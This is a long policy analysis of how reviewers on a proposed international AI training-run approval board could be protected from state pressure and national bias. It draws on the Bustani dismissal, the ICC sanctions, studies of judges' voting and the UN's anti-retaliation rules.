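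The commission formally only makes recommendations, but a 1994 agreement makes a favourable one very hard to overturn. A simple majority of the experts present and voting can recommend an application. The Council can reject that recommendation only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority within each of the groups of states into which it is divided. If the Council does not act by a deadline, normally 60 days, the application is approved. The authority has granted about thirty exploration contracts under this system. The commission usually meets behind closed doors, so there is little evidence about how members treat applications from their own governments. If State A had its request before a body like this, it would concentrate on the experts, because once a bare majority of them backed the request, its opponents would need two-thirds of the Council to block it.

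### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In 2000 the member states unanimously renewed his appointment, a year early, for a second term due to end in May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed. American officials accused him of bad management and of acting without consulting governments. Bustani thought the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If he had succeeded, his inspectors could have gone there while the United States was preparing its case for war.

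The United States asked Brazil to recall José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, although he did not work for Brazil. In March 2002 a motion of no confidence in the organisation's Executive Council failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, then called a special conference of all member states. The conference removed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the states taking part had voted against him, but the motion passed because abstentions did not count.

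Each of those states had promised, in Article VIII of the convention, not to seek to influence the Director-General in his work. The promise did little to protect Bustani when the same states voted on whether to keep him. His own government supported him but had only one of the votes.

Bustani took his case to the ILO's administrative tribunal, which also hears complaints from staff of the chemical weapons organisation. The organisation argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by the conference. In Judgment 2232, of July 2003, the tribunal held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision whatever the motives, and that this one was unlawful. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that if the states that appointed him could dismiss him whenever they liked, every official would be vulnerable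 to pressure and political change.

The tribunal awarded him the pay he would have earned for the rest of his term, with some deductions, and €50,000 for the injury to his reputation and feelings. It did not reinstate him, and by then an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had been doing the job for a year.

This pressure came from a foreign power rather than the official's own government, but it still matters to an AI board because the reviewer from State A relies on her Director-General for protection, and the Council can recall the Director-General under either of MIRI's drafts. A judgment like Bustani's would make an unjustified recall more expensive, but a state that badly wanted a training run would probably be willing to pay a few years' salary.

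### American scientists and the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, depends on scientists whose time is paid for by other employers. Governments nominate candidates for its senior posts and vote together to fill them. When a scientist from a rich country co-chairs a working group, that country usually also funds the group's support office. The IPCC has a conflict-of-interest policy for people in these posts, but they generally keep their ordinary jobs.

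In July 2023 the member governments elected Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, as co-chair of the working group on reducing emissions. The panel met in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025 to agree on outlines for its next major assessment. The new American administration kept its delegation away. NASA announced that Calvin would not travel either, and ended the contract for the staff who supported her working group.

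The meeting went ahead without Calvin. Delegates agreed on the outlines but not on a timetable. In March NASA closed the office of the chief scientist, and Calvin lost her job. The closure was part of much wider cuts to the American government, and nobody has shown that her work for the IPCC was the reason.

The United States employed Calvin, so it could keep her away by refusing to send her, without arresting her, canceling her passport or asking the IPCC to dismiss her. A government could do the same to a reviewer who kept a post in a national laboratory, but this would not serve every purpose. If an exemption needs five votes out of nine, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. State A would therefore gain nothing by keeping its national away from the vote on its own request, but State B could keep its national at home to help block that request.

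The US government was not nominating authors for the next IPCC assessment, so a group of universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, set up an alliance to do so. This partly solved the problem, because the IPCC also accepts nominations from observer organisations. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

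## Can sanctions get around immunity?

The American government has also put heavy pressure on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague by forbidding banks and companies to deal with them. It does not employ these officials, and most of them are foreigners living abroad. The court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The United States is not one of its 125 member states.

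In November 2024 a panel of ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges found reason to believe that the two men had restricted humanitarian aid to Gaza and intentionally targeted civilians. Israeli officials deny the allegations. President Trump responded to the warrants in February 2025 with Executive Order 14203.

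### How Executive Order 14203 works

In *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court*, Trump (2025) declared a national emergency over the court's attempts to investigate or prosecute Americans, or citizens of allies such as Israel, without their country's consent. The declaration allowed him to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President freeze foreigners' property in response to an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad.

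The secretary of state first designates a foreigner who has taken part in such a case or helped somebody who did. The Treasury then adds the name to a public list, without having to warn the person beforehand. The order then freezes whatever the person owns in the United States or has placed with an American company anywhere. It also bars the person and any spouse and children from entering the country. Americans, including the foreign branches of American companies, may not give the person money, goods or services, or accept any from the person.

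Anyone who breaks these rules, even by accident, can face a civil fine of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the complaint in *Iverson v. Trump* (2025), a lawsuit by an American prosecutor at the court. A deliberate breach can bring a $1 million fine and twenty years in prison. A foreign company that helps a designated person can end up on the list itself, and few large banks would risk losing access to the American financial system for one customer.

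The Treasury can make exceptions to sanctions by issuing licences. Its July 2025 rules included six general licences, according to the law firm Willkie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement ICC-related EO 14203* (2025). It can also grant a specific licence to one person.

The order named only Karim Khan, the court's British chief prosecutor. By mid-2026, the sanctions list also included his deputies, eight judges, a United Nations expert and three Palestinian human rights groups, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Kimberly Prost et al v. Donald J. Trump et al*.

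### Why immunity did not protect the judges

Functional immunity keeps courts and police from acting against an official over her official work, but sanctions don't require action by either. Nobody has charged or sued the sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, so they have no proceeding in which to plead immunity. A bank that closes a judge's account is obeying a law addressed to the bank. Even diplomatic immunity would not help much, because it does not stop a software company from cancelling an ambassador's account. The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, gives its judges roughly the same immunity as diplomats while they are on court business.

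A lawyer could argue that a government order freezing someone's assets is a form of legal process. This argument might work against a state that had accepted the immunity, but the United States never joined the Rome Statute. Even if the argument succeeded, a private company could still drop the person as a customer.

Three of the judges, Kimberly Prost of Canada, Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda and Reine Alapini-Gansou of Benin, sued in June 2026. All three live in the Netherlands. In *Prost v. Trump* (2026), they state that because of the sanctions they can no longer use credit cards or banking services, book travel, or use platforms such as Amazon and Google. Some can't get health insurance.

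The judges gave this account in a complaint meant to persuade a court, but it fits what happened to Khan. Quell (2025), in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, reported that Khan's bank accounts in Britain were blocked, although Britain is a member of the ICC. Staff told her that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

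The judges had better job security than most reviewers would. They serve a non-renewable nine-year term, so a hint about reappointment like the one State A might make would not have worked on them. They also swear in open court to act "honourably, faithfully, impartially and conscientiously". But the sanctions affected their daily lives, which neither their terms of office nor their oath covers.

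### American staff and their own government

Under the order, the secretary of state can designate only foreigners, not American employees of the court. But the US government can prosecute those Americans for helping a colleague who has been designated. Khan's designation was therefore dangerous for the Americans in his office. The office's staff of about 380 work under his direction, and it brings nearly all its cases in his name, so a legal memo or a witness interview might count as a service to him.

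The court's lawyers warned American staff that they risked arrest if they went home to visit their families. Quell reports that six senior officials had left the court by May 2025 because of concerns about sanctions, but does not give their nationalities.

Eric Iverson, an American army veteran who had worked at the court since 2010, led its investigation of atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan. None of his cases involved Americans or their allies. The US government had supported the investigation for years, and the State Department had offered up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest of Ahmad Harun, one of the men Iverson was prosecuting. But after Khan's designation, Iverson stopped supervising investigations and contacting witnesses because he feared prosecution. He was one of the few Arabic speakers on the Darfur team and handled its most sensitive sources.

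A professional association applied to the Treasury in April for a licence covering Iverson and other members, but got no answer. Iverson sued on 5 May, arguing that the order violated his First Amendment right to free speech and exceeded the President's powers. He withdrew the case eight days later because the Treasury had given him a specific licence, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Iverson v. Trump*.

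Iverson's lawyers at Human Rights First called the licence a concession that he had been right. The outcome was good for him, but no judge had ruled on his claims, so other Americans at the court could not rely on it and would have to ask for their own licences or sue. A government can therefore settle with an employee who has a strong case and leave the others afraid.

### What American courts protected

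Americans outside the court did win rulings. In July 2025 Nancy Torresen, a federal judge in Maine, temporarily blocked the government from enforcing the order against two human rights advocates. According to JNS's *Court freezes Trump's ICC sanctions on basis of free speech violations*, she found that the order seemed to restrict "substantially more speech than necessary" because it banned speech that helped the prosecutor even when that speech had nothing to do with the United States or its allies.

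Later that month, Judge Jesse Furman in New York permanently protected two law professors from the order. Both had advised the prosecutor's office and trained its staff. SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman permanently enjoins executive order penalizing providing services to sanctioned persons* explains that Furman considered the order a restriction on the content of speech because the professors could speak freely only if they did not benefit the prosecutor. American courts apply strict scrutiny to such restrictions, so the government must show that it has a compelling interest and has limited speech no more than that interest requires.

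Milaninia, a former ICC prosecutor, had expected the opposite results, writing in *Legal Challenges Mount Against Renewed U.S. Sanctions on the ICC* (2025) that Iverson had the strongest case and that outside advocates might have the hardest time. The outside advocates got judgments, perhaps partly because the government did not end their cases by granting them licenses.

At first each ruling protected only the people who had sued. But on 23 November 2026, in a case brought by two American campaign groups, a federal judge barred the government from punishing any American for sharing evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC. Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine Human Rights Work*, reports that the ruling also covers sharing information with the three Palestinian groups and the UN expert. It is less clear whether the ruling would protect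 a salaried prosecutor, who does much more for the court than hand over evidence.

The UN expert is Francesca Albanese, an Italian living in Tunisia and the Special Rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. She had urged the court to prosecute Israeli officials and, in a July 2025 UN report, executives of American companies. The secretary of state designated her for sanctions a week after that report. The UN refused to let her challenge the designation, so her husband and her daughter, who is an American citizen, sued instead.

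The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the sanctions in May 2026 because they probably violated her right to free speech. A month later, in *Cali v. Trump* (2026), the D.C. Circuit put them back into force while the government appealed, except where they conflicted with licences for her family. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. He also thought the harm to the family during the appeal was modest, since they had not lived in the United States for over ten years.

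Prost and her two colleagues argued instead that the President had exceeded his emergency powers, denied them due process and acted arbitrarily. The due process claim may also be difficult. Katsas accepted that foreigners can invoke due process to defend property in the United States, but that does little to help a judge whose main problem is with a Dutch bank.

| Who | What the American government can do | What American courts had done |
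|---|---|---|
| Foreign judges and prosecutors | Freeze their assets, bar their entry, and forbid Americans to serve them | Three judges' lawsuit was still open on 9 October 2026 |
| Albanese, a foreign expert working for the UN | Freeze her assets, bar her entry, and forbid Americans to serve her | Blocked the sanctions in May 2026, then restored them in June during an appeal |
| American staff of the court | Fine or imprison them for helping a designated colleague | Nothing in Iverson's case, which ended with a licence |
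| Americans outside the court | Fine or imprison them for helping a designated person | Protected individual plaintiffs from July 2025, and all Americans who share evidence from November 2026 |

The American plaintiffs won under the U.S. Constitution, as had the Americans who ended the loyalty checks forty years earlier. None of these rulings relied on the immunity of international officials.

### From individual officials to the whole court

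On 18 August 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Tomoko Akane, the International Criminal Court's president and a former Japanese prosecutor, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer from Senegal. The court called the sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). Akane warned of "the demise of international rule of law".

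The United States designated the whole International Criminal Court (ICC) for sanctions on 9 October. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," said Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals who provide services to the court. They could therefore affect its payroll, software and insurance all at once. An American employee's ordinary work would presumably count as a service to a designated employer, even if she never dealt with a designated colleague.

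The American government's main argument is that the International Criminal Court (ICC) has no authority over American or Israeli citizens because neither country has joined it. It also fears that foreign judges could put American soldiers and leaders on trial, a worry Congress raised in a 2002 law. Weller (2026), in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC*, accepts that the American objection draws on the principle of consent, an old one in international law.

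The court answers that its members can give it jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory, whoever commits them. A state may try a foreigner for a crime on its territory without the consent of the foreigner's government, and any state may try certain grave international crimes. Weller argues that states that each hold these powers should be able to give them to a joint court. He is less convinced by the court's comparison between its founding and that of the United Nations, a comparison he calls "somewhat daring".

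The dispute over jurisdiction explains only part of the order. Even if the United States is right about jurisdiction over its soldiers, it would still have no need to stop an American from prosecuting Sudanese suspects whom it wanted in prison.

### What member states could do about it

The European Union's blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions and let people harmed by those sanctions sue in European courts. In 2025, European governments were considering using it to help the court. Milaninia expected it to help little because it cannot stop American authorities from punishing a company or protect anyone who depends on the American financial system. A European bank could have to choose between a fine in Europe and the loss of its dollar business.

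Smaller precautions are more practical but protect less. Khan changed his email provider, and a non-governmental organisation that helped the court find witnesses moved its money out of American banks. Such steps reduce the number of American companies that can cut off a service, but a Swiss or Dutch company will still fear being sanctioned itself.

The committee that represents member states between their meetings called on Washington to revoke the sanctions immediately. The full membership met at the end of November 2026 to discuss how to delay or soften the sanctions and who might lead talks with the United States. Diplomats did not expect agreement on reforms, but several told van den Berg privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries. If members narrowed that power, the sanctions would have achieved part of their purpose even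 if no judge had changed her mind.

### What changed in the court's work

The sanctions disrupted work that depended on staff and outside help. Iverson's lawyer said in May 2025 that the Darfur investigation had stopped, even as reports of new atrocities mounted. Leaders of two American human rights organisations told Quell that their groups had stopped working with the court, and one senior employee said colleagues no longer replied to the court's emails. These people were afraid of what the government might do, although they had not lost a case or received a fine.

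Judges Prost, Bossa and Alapini-Gansou say they have resisted the pressure, and no public evidence contradicts them. Rubio's demand in October 2026 that the court end its "threats" suggests that the court had not done what the US government wanted. But a judge who had become a little more cautious would be unlikely to say so, and the court keeps its deliberations secret.

The court also had problems that Washington did not cause. Three member states, two of them in the EU, refused to carry out its arrest warrants in the year before May 2025. In July 2026 the members voted to dismiss Khan after disputed allegations that he had sexually assaulted an employee, as AFP reported in *ICC members vote to dismiss embattled prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). Milaninia had argued a year earlier that the sanctions were making this kind of problem worse, because the court's leaders could reject fair criticism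 as political. So it would be wrong to blame every departure or delay since 2025 on the executive order.

### If the sanctioning state has joined the body

State A would have a weaker case against an AI board than the United States has against the court, because it would have accepted the board's authority over its training runs when it joined the treaty. If the treaty copied Article 100 and extended it to experts, State A would also have promised not to influence the reviewers, and sanctions meant to change their votes would break that promise.

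Albanese's case suggests that a state's membership in an organisation may not be enough to protect the organisation's experts from that state's sanctions. The United States belongs to the UN and has joined the 1946 Convention, which covers experts like her. Its government could reply that it sanctioned her for helping the ICC, and that a freeze on her assets is not legal process. Katsas's opinion dealt only with the American Constitution and the balance of harms, so it did not settle either point. Still, a member state sanctioned a UN expert partly because of recommendations she made in her UN work, and the UN would not let her contest the sanctions.

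Membership would help more if State A threatened its own citizen as the United States threatened Iverson. Suppose State A sanctions the board's foreign Director-General and then charges the reviewer with providing services to him. The charge would concern her official work, so functional immunity should block it if State A had accepted that immunity without a valid reservation. Iverson had no such defence because his government had never joined the Rome Statute. The reviewer's bank might still close her account, because its managers would worry more about their own liability than hers.

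The reviewer could also face sanctions from State B, which wants the run refused. As a foreigner abroad, she would get as little help from State B's constitution as Albanese has had from the American one. The sanctions would work only if State B controlled something she or her bank needed. Most countries don't, but the United States does, and a country able to train frontier models is more likely than most to have large banks or software companies.

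Even successful lawsuits took too long to help when a vote is only days away. Iverson got his licence three months after the order, and the two law professors waited nearly six months for their judgment.

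## Do sworn officials favour their own country?

A reviewer may favour State A even if nobody has threatened her or offered her anything. She may trust its engineers because she trained with some of them, or believe the world is safer when State A leads. The best evidence about this kind of bias comes from international judges. They swear to be impartial, hear the same arguments as their colleagues and cast votes that researchers can count.

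### Votes at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice has fifteen permanent judges, each from a different state. A state that appears before it without a national on the bench may appoint an extra, ad hoc judge for that case. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) examined votes from 1946 to 2004. Judges supported the state they came from, or the one that had appointed them, about 90% of the time. When their own state was not involved, they tended to favour states about as rich as their own.

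A judge's vote for their own state doesn't prove bias, because the state may be right. In 2014 the Court ruled for Australia in a dispute over Japanese whaling in the Antarctic. The Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada, dissented, but so did the judges from France, Morocco and Somalia, so nobody could tell from that case alone whether his nationality had influenced him. Researchers therefore compare many votes. They don't have to decide who was legally right, because they can use the votes of judges from uninvolved states to gauge how persuasive each side was. If nationality made no difference, judges whose own state was in the case would support it about as often as their colleagues did.

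Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, repeated the test on the 18 cases from 2005 to 2016 in which the Court voted on the substance of a dispute.

| | Votes for the state that brought the case | Votes for the state defending it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from, or appointed by, that state | 15 of 17 (88%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Judges with no state in the case | 119 of 235 (51%) | 116 of 235 (49%) |

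The gap is 37 percentage points for the states that sued and 40 for those that were sued. In 17 of the 18 cases each side had its own judge, and in 13 of those the two judges voted in opposite directions after hearing the same arguments. In the other four, the Court was unanimous, so one judge voted against the state that had appointed him. No judge in the sample voted against his own state unless the Court was unanimous.

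These numbers probably exaggerate how much a reviewer would favour their own country. Of the 35 judges with a state in the case, 33 were ad hoc. A government appoints an ad hoc judge when it already knows what the dispute is about, and it need not choose a compatriot (Costa Rica once picked a Brazilian). Some of the gap must come from governments choosing lawyers who already agreed with them. Ma and Guo also cite an older count by Il Ro Suh, covering 1922 to 1967, in which about 91% of ad hoc judges but only 70% of permanent ones supported their own governments. The reviewer from State A, who sits for four years and rules on everybody's requests, is more like a permanent judge. But the 70% comes without a figure for uninvolved judges, so we can't tell how much of that support was bias.

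Even a moderate leaning could matter on a board of nine. If a decision needs five votes and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, State A's request succeeds half the time. If the reviewer from State A instead votes yes 70% of the time, the chance rises to about 55%, and if she votes yes 88% of the time, to about 60%. At the International Court, the two sides' judges usually cancel each other out, but State A's request has no named opponent whose reviewer could offset her vote. These figures also leave out any colleagues she might persuade during the discussion.

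### Friends and rivals of the state

The other eight members may have leanings too. In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) used the Court's divided votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale, with those who often voted together close to one another. He then compared these positions with those of the judges' home states, which earlier researchers had estimated from votes in the UN General Assembly. In both the Court and the Assembly, the main division was between more and less pro-Western positions. Judges from states that were far apart in the Assembly were more likely to disagree in court, and judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to support an anti-Western litigant.

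Because this method leaves out unanimous decisions, it shows how judges split when they disagree, but not how often politics changes a result. Researchers also disagree about which ties matter. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on votes from 1946 to 2015, reports that judges voted with judges from regional and military allies, whereas Posner and de Figueiredo found no significant effect for region or NATO membership. Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth for 2005 to 2016.

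They did conclude that judges favour states that speak their own country's main language, but the evidence for this is thin. Judges whose own state was not a party backed a defending state that shared their language in 11 of 14 votes, but a suing state that shared it in only 7 of 16. A few cases could easily produce that difference. The evidence about a judge's own state is much stronger because it points the same way in both periods, whether that state is suing or defending.

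### Judges who wanted another term

A judge may favour her state because she shares its outlook or because she needs something from it. The European Court of Human Rights offers a way to distinguish these reasons. Each member state has one judge there, who sits on cases against the state that nominated her.

In a 2008 study of dissents at this court, the political scientist Erik Voeten found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments, but no sign of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. Judges from former socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments, apparently because they wanted to correct a particular kind of injustice. A reviewer who had left State A's laboratories in disgust might likewise judge State A more strictly than other reviewers would.

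A rule change provided stronger evidence that career incentives affect judges. Until 2010, a judge could serve another term if her state nominated her again. The members then made terms non-renewable, effective immediately for sitting judges, and the judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them fell significantly. Because sitting judges changed their behaviour, the fall can't be explained just by governments choosing a different kind of judge. At least part of the earlier bias must have come from the hope of reappointment.

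Molbæk-Steensig found in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that, after the reform, judges also wrote more separate opinions, with more of these criticising the judge's own state and fewer defending it. Judges were more likely to treat a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their governments on how to fix it.

Judges have reason to think that governments consider their record. *Shaping the Bench*, a study of the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows that reappointment depended on judges' ideology and influence. In *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warned that a state might still have some leverage over a serving judge even though terms were no longer renewable. The reviewer from State A has a renewable term, as judges on that court did before 2010.

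### What officials say about their loyalties

Most international officials never cast a public vote, so researchers often ask them about their loyalties instead. *Are international bureaucracies vehicles for the common good?* (Veggeland and Trondal, 2012) draws on 121 interviews with permanent officials at the European Commission, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether nationality mattered in daily work and which institutions the officials felt attached to. In all three organisations, the researchers found officials who identified with the organisation and its goals. This loyalty was associated with long service, where the officials had worked before, and the organisation's size and power.

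Similarly, national officials on loan to the European Commission often say that their loyalties follow the office they work in. *The behavioural logics of international public servants* (2022) reports on a survey of 137 of the African Union Commission's roughly 1,700 staff. Respondents identified most with their own department, then with the organisation and their profession, and least with their home government. This is striking because member states keep tight control of the African Union.

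These answers are encouraging, especially for a board that would have to borrow many of its reviewers. But serving one's own government is misconduct, and an official might not admit to it even in an anonymous survey. She may also be mistaken about her own behaviour. Christensen and Yesilkagit (2018), in *International public administrations*, argue that researchers in this field rely too heavily on an organisation's structure to explain how its officials behave, although those officials face competing pressures and may handle them in different ways. An official can be loyal to her department in most of her work and still favour her government on a file it cares about.

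### Nationality and lending

Decisions about loans are closer to what a reviewer would do. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a "mission chief" has primary responsibility for each country the Fund deals with. In *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024) followed 835 mission chiefs from 1980 to 2016 and coded more than 15,000 conditions attached to IMF loans. Because the same chief handled several countries over a career, the researchers could measure how demanding that chief had been elsewhere, allowing for each country's economy, and test whether this predicted how demanding the chief's next programme would be.

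An IMF mission chief who was one standard deviation more demanding than average in her other postings added about 2.2 conditions, or 6%. Chiefs who had favoured free markets elsewhere also asked for more liberalisation. Part of this came from their education, since graduates of strongly pro-market economics departments demanded more spending cuts. Lang and colleagues found no significant evidence that working at the IMF reduced these differences over time.

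Their subject was ideology rather than nationality. *Playing Favorites* (2014) likewise attributes favourable treatment by the IMF to beliefs its officials shared with the borrowing country's policy-makers. Neither work shows that a country gets a better deal when one of its own citizens handles the loan.

Anyone trying to show that would have to account for how managers assign staff. Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, collected data on 3,643 World Bank project leaders and 431 IMF representatives posted to member countries. Richer and more powerful countries tended to get staff with Western nationalities and elite university degrees. So if Western staff appeared generous, the reason might be the power of the countries they dealt with. Lang and colleagues checked for a related problem and found that a country's economic and political situation did not predict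 the leanings of its next mission chief.

Their results for close American allies matter most for an AI board. In those countries, a mission chief's personal leaning had no significant effect on the conditions. Lang and colleagues had expected this, because powerful governments step in only when they care about the outcome. Governments would care about State A's run of 3×10^25 FLOP, so the reviewer's own opinions might matter less than the pressure on her. She would still be harder to overrule than an economist who reports to a manager, because she has a vote.

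### What the oath can have changed

All the judges in these studies had promised to be impartial, and the gap remained. The promise may have narrowed it, but nobody can measure by how much without a group of similar judges who never made the promise, and no such group exists.

The 2005–2016 votes limit how much effect an oath can have had. Of the 35 judges with a state in the case, 31 voted for their own side, so an oath can have turned at most four votes against a judge's own side. All four were cast in cases where every other judge also voted against the state, so embarrassment at dissenting alone might have been enough to explain them. This limit applies to a group made up almost entirely of ad hoc judges, and Suh's 70% for permanent judges leaves more room for an oath to have worked. An oath could also affect things that a count of votes misses, such as how fairly a judge summarises the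 other side's argument.

The European reform of 2010 changed judges' prospects of reappointment but not their oath, and the judges then favoured their own states less. The oath had therefore left some bias that a different career rule could reduce. A comparison of League of Nations staff before and after their 1932 oath is less useful evidence and would not settle the question, because the Italian and German governments were tightening their control over their nationals at the same time.

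A new board could run a small experiment. Before taking office, candidates could assess invented applications, with State A's name on some copies and State B's on others. Half of the candidates could sign the declaration first. If those who had signed were less influenced by the name, the board would have some evidence that signing helps. But the candidates would know that their answers had no consequences, and an effect measured right after signing might not last through four years in office.

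### Why a vote about AI risk is harder to read

Votes on training runs would give researchers much less to work with. Suppose State A makes three requests during the reviewer's term, and her colleagues approve about half of such requests. Even an unbiased reviewer would vote yes all three times about one time in eight. Five yes votes out of five would be stronger evidence of bias, since an unbiased reviewer would have that record only about one time in 32. But a moratorium that granted one state five exemptions in four years would barely restrict it. Ma and Guo needed twelve years of judgments to collect 35 votes by judges whose own state was a party to the case.

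Two reviewers can also disagree about a training run without either being biased. One may put the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 5%. Two who agree on 2% may still vote differently, because one thinks a medical model is worth that risk and the other doesn't. Love of country could affect a reviewer's estimate or how much risk she accepts, but her vote wouldn't show whether it had done either. Later events won't show this either, because if the board refuses, nobody trains the model, and if it approves and nothing goes wrong, it may just have been lucky.

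The reviewer from State A may also know things that her colleagues don't. She may have worked with State A's engineers and have good grounds for trusting their safety tests. Lord Phillimore, one of the lawyers who designed the first world court in 1920, wanted national judges on the bench partly so that the court would understand questions requiring specialised knowledge. A higher rate of yes votes for State A could come from such knowledge, from loyalty or from both. At the International Court, researchers can compare a judge with the one from the opposing state, who often knows her own state equally well and reaches the opposite conclusion. Researchers can't make that comparison here because there is no judge from an opposing state.

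Comparing a reviewer's votes for her own state with her votes for other states would not reveal every bias. If engineers in State A generally think that large models are safe, a reviewer who trained there may vote yes to every request, whoever makes it. She would approve State A's requests at the same rate as other states', but if State A makes most of the requests, it gets most of the benefit.

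## What protects a reviewer who reports pressure?

A reviewer can report a telephone call from State A the same day, whereas bias may take years of votes to detect. She would then depend on her oath, her immunity, and rules against retaliation, which is harm done to someone for reporting wrongdoing. These rules were written mainly for employees who uncover fraud or abuse at work.

### How a report moves through the UN

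Secretary-General António Guterres issued the UN's current rules, *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), in January 2017 and revised them that November. The revised version is still in force, according to the UN Ethics Office's *Documents and Resources*. The main stages have not changed.

The UN protects reports about staff members who break its rules, and reports about "wrongdoing by any person" that would clearly harm the organisation's interests, operations or governance. The second category covers the official from State A, who is not UN staff, because an attempt to fix a vote harms governance. The person reporting must act in good faith, within six years of learning of the misconduct, and must supply information or evidence that supports a reasonable belief that it occurred. Rumours are not protected, and a deliberately false report is itself misconduct.

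The reviewer would take her report to the Office of Internal Oversight Services, which employs the UN's investigators, or to the head of her department or of human resources. Under the January text, she could go outside the UN only to avert a serious danger, substantive damage to the UN's operations or a breach of law. The internal route would also have to be unusable, for example because she had a well-founded fear of retaliation by the person she should report to, or had gone six months without a written answer. She also could not accept payment.

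If the investigators think she is at risk, they can, with her consent, alert the Ethics Office, which can ask senior managers to watch over her position. If somebody harms or threatens her anyway, she has six months to ask the Ethics Office for protection. The office first decides whether she made a protected report and whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough initial evidence that the report contributed to the harm. It aims to do this within 30 days of receiving all the information.

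The investigators then aim to finish within 120 days. Meanwhile, the Ethics Office can recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the harmful decision, move the reviewer to another post or put her on full-pay leave. The UN's administration must now show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without her report, or that it did not mean to punish or intimidate her. If it fails, the Ethics Office can recommend reinstating her, transferring her or disciplining whoever retaliated.

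Managers have 30 days to answer that recommendation, and the Secretary-General has another 30 if the Ethics Office is dissatisfied. So even if everyone met every deadline, the process could take seven months from the day her file was complete and end long after the board's vote.

### How often the Ethics Office finds retaliation

Five years of figures appear in the UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026). The office covers about 46,800 people.

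| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Prima facie cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Retaliation found after investigation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 14 findings of retaliation against 223 completed reviews, or about 6%. From 2006 to 2016, by Stoyanova's count, the office reviewed 153 claims and found retaliation in five, about 3%. Both rates are rough because an investigation often ends in a later year than the review that started it. A low rate could mean that many complaints are really quarrels with a manager, or that retaliation is hard to prove. The figures don't show which explanation is right or how many complaints involved a government.

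In 2018 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines the whole UN system, surveyed staff to find out how many people never complain, and rated 23 whistle-blower policies against five criteria of good practice (Cronin and Afifi, 2018, *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations*). No policy fully met all five. About 45% of respondents had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, but fewer than half of those had reported it. Of those who had reported misconduct or taken part in an oversight inquiry, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation, and only 40% of that group reported the retaliation. Most who reported it went to a manager or to human resources and did not go to the ethics office.

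Job security mattered as well. Among witnesses to misconduct, 51% of permanent staff had reported it, compared with 39% of temporary staff. Temporary staff may have seen less serious misconduct, but fear for their contracts is the more obvious explanation. The reviewer from State A, who has a four-year term and hopes for another, could have the same fear.

Cronin and Afifi also wanted an independent appeal for people whose complaints an ethics office rejects. They noted that the ILO's tribunal had ruled for the complainant in 66% of retaliation-related cases, all from organisations with no such appeal. UN Secretariat staff could already request a second review from the head of another UN body's ethics office, who acted as alternate chair of a joint panel.

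Some protections have improved since. The Ethics Office now reports directly to the General Assembly instead of through the Secretary-General. The investigators referred 29 people at risk of retaliation to the office between 2023 and 2025, and none in the previous two years. A review can also change the result. In 2025 the panel's chair reviewed ten decisions by other UN bodies' ethics offices and overturned four.

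### The policy stops at the UN's own door

If State A's ministry of education dismissed the reviewer from her university because she reported the call, the Ethics Office could fully believe her complaint and still have nobody to send its recommendations to. State A would not have to disprove retaliation to the UN, because the burden of proof falls only on the UN's own administration.

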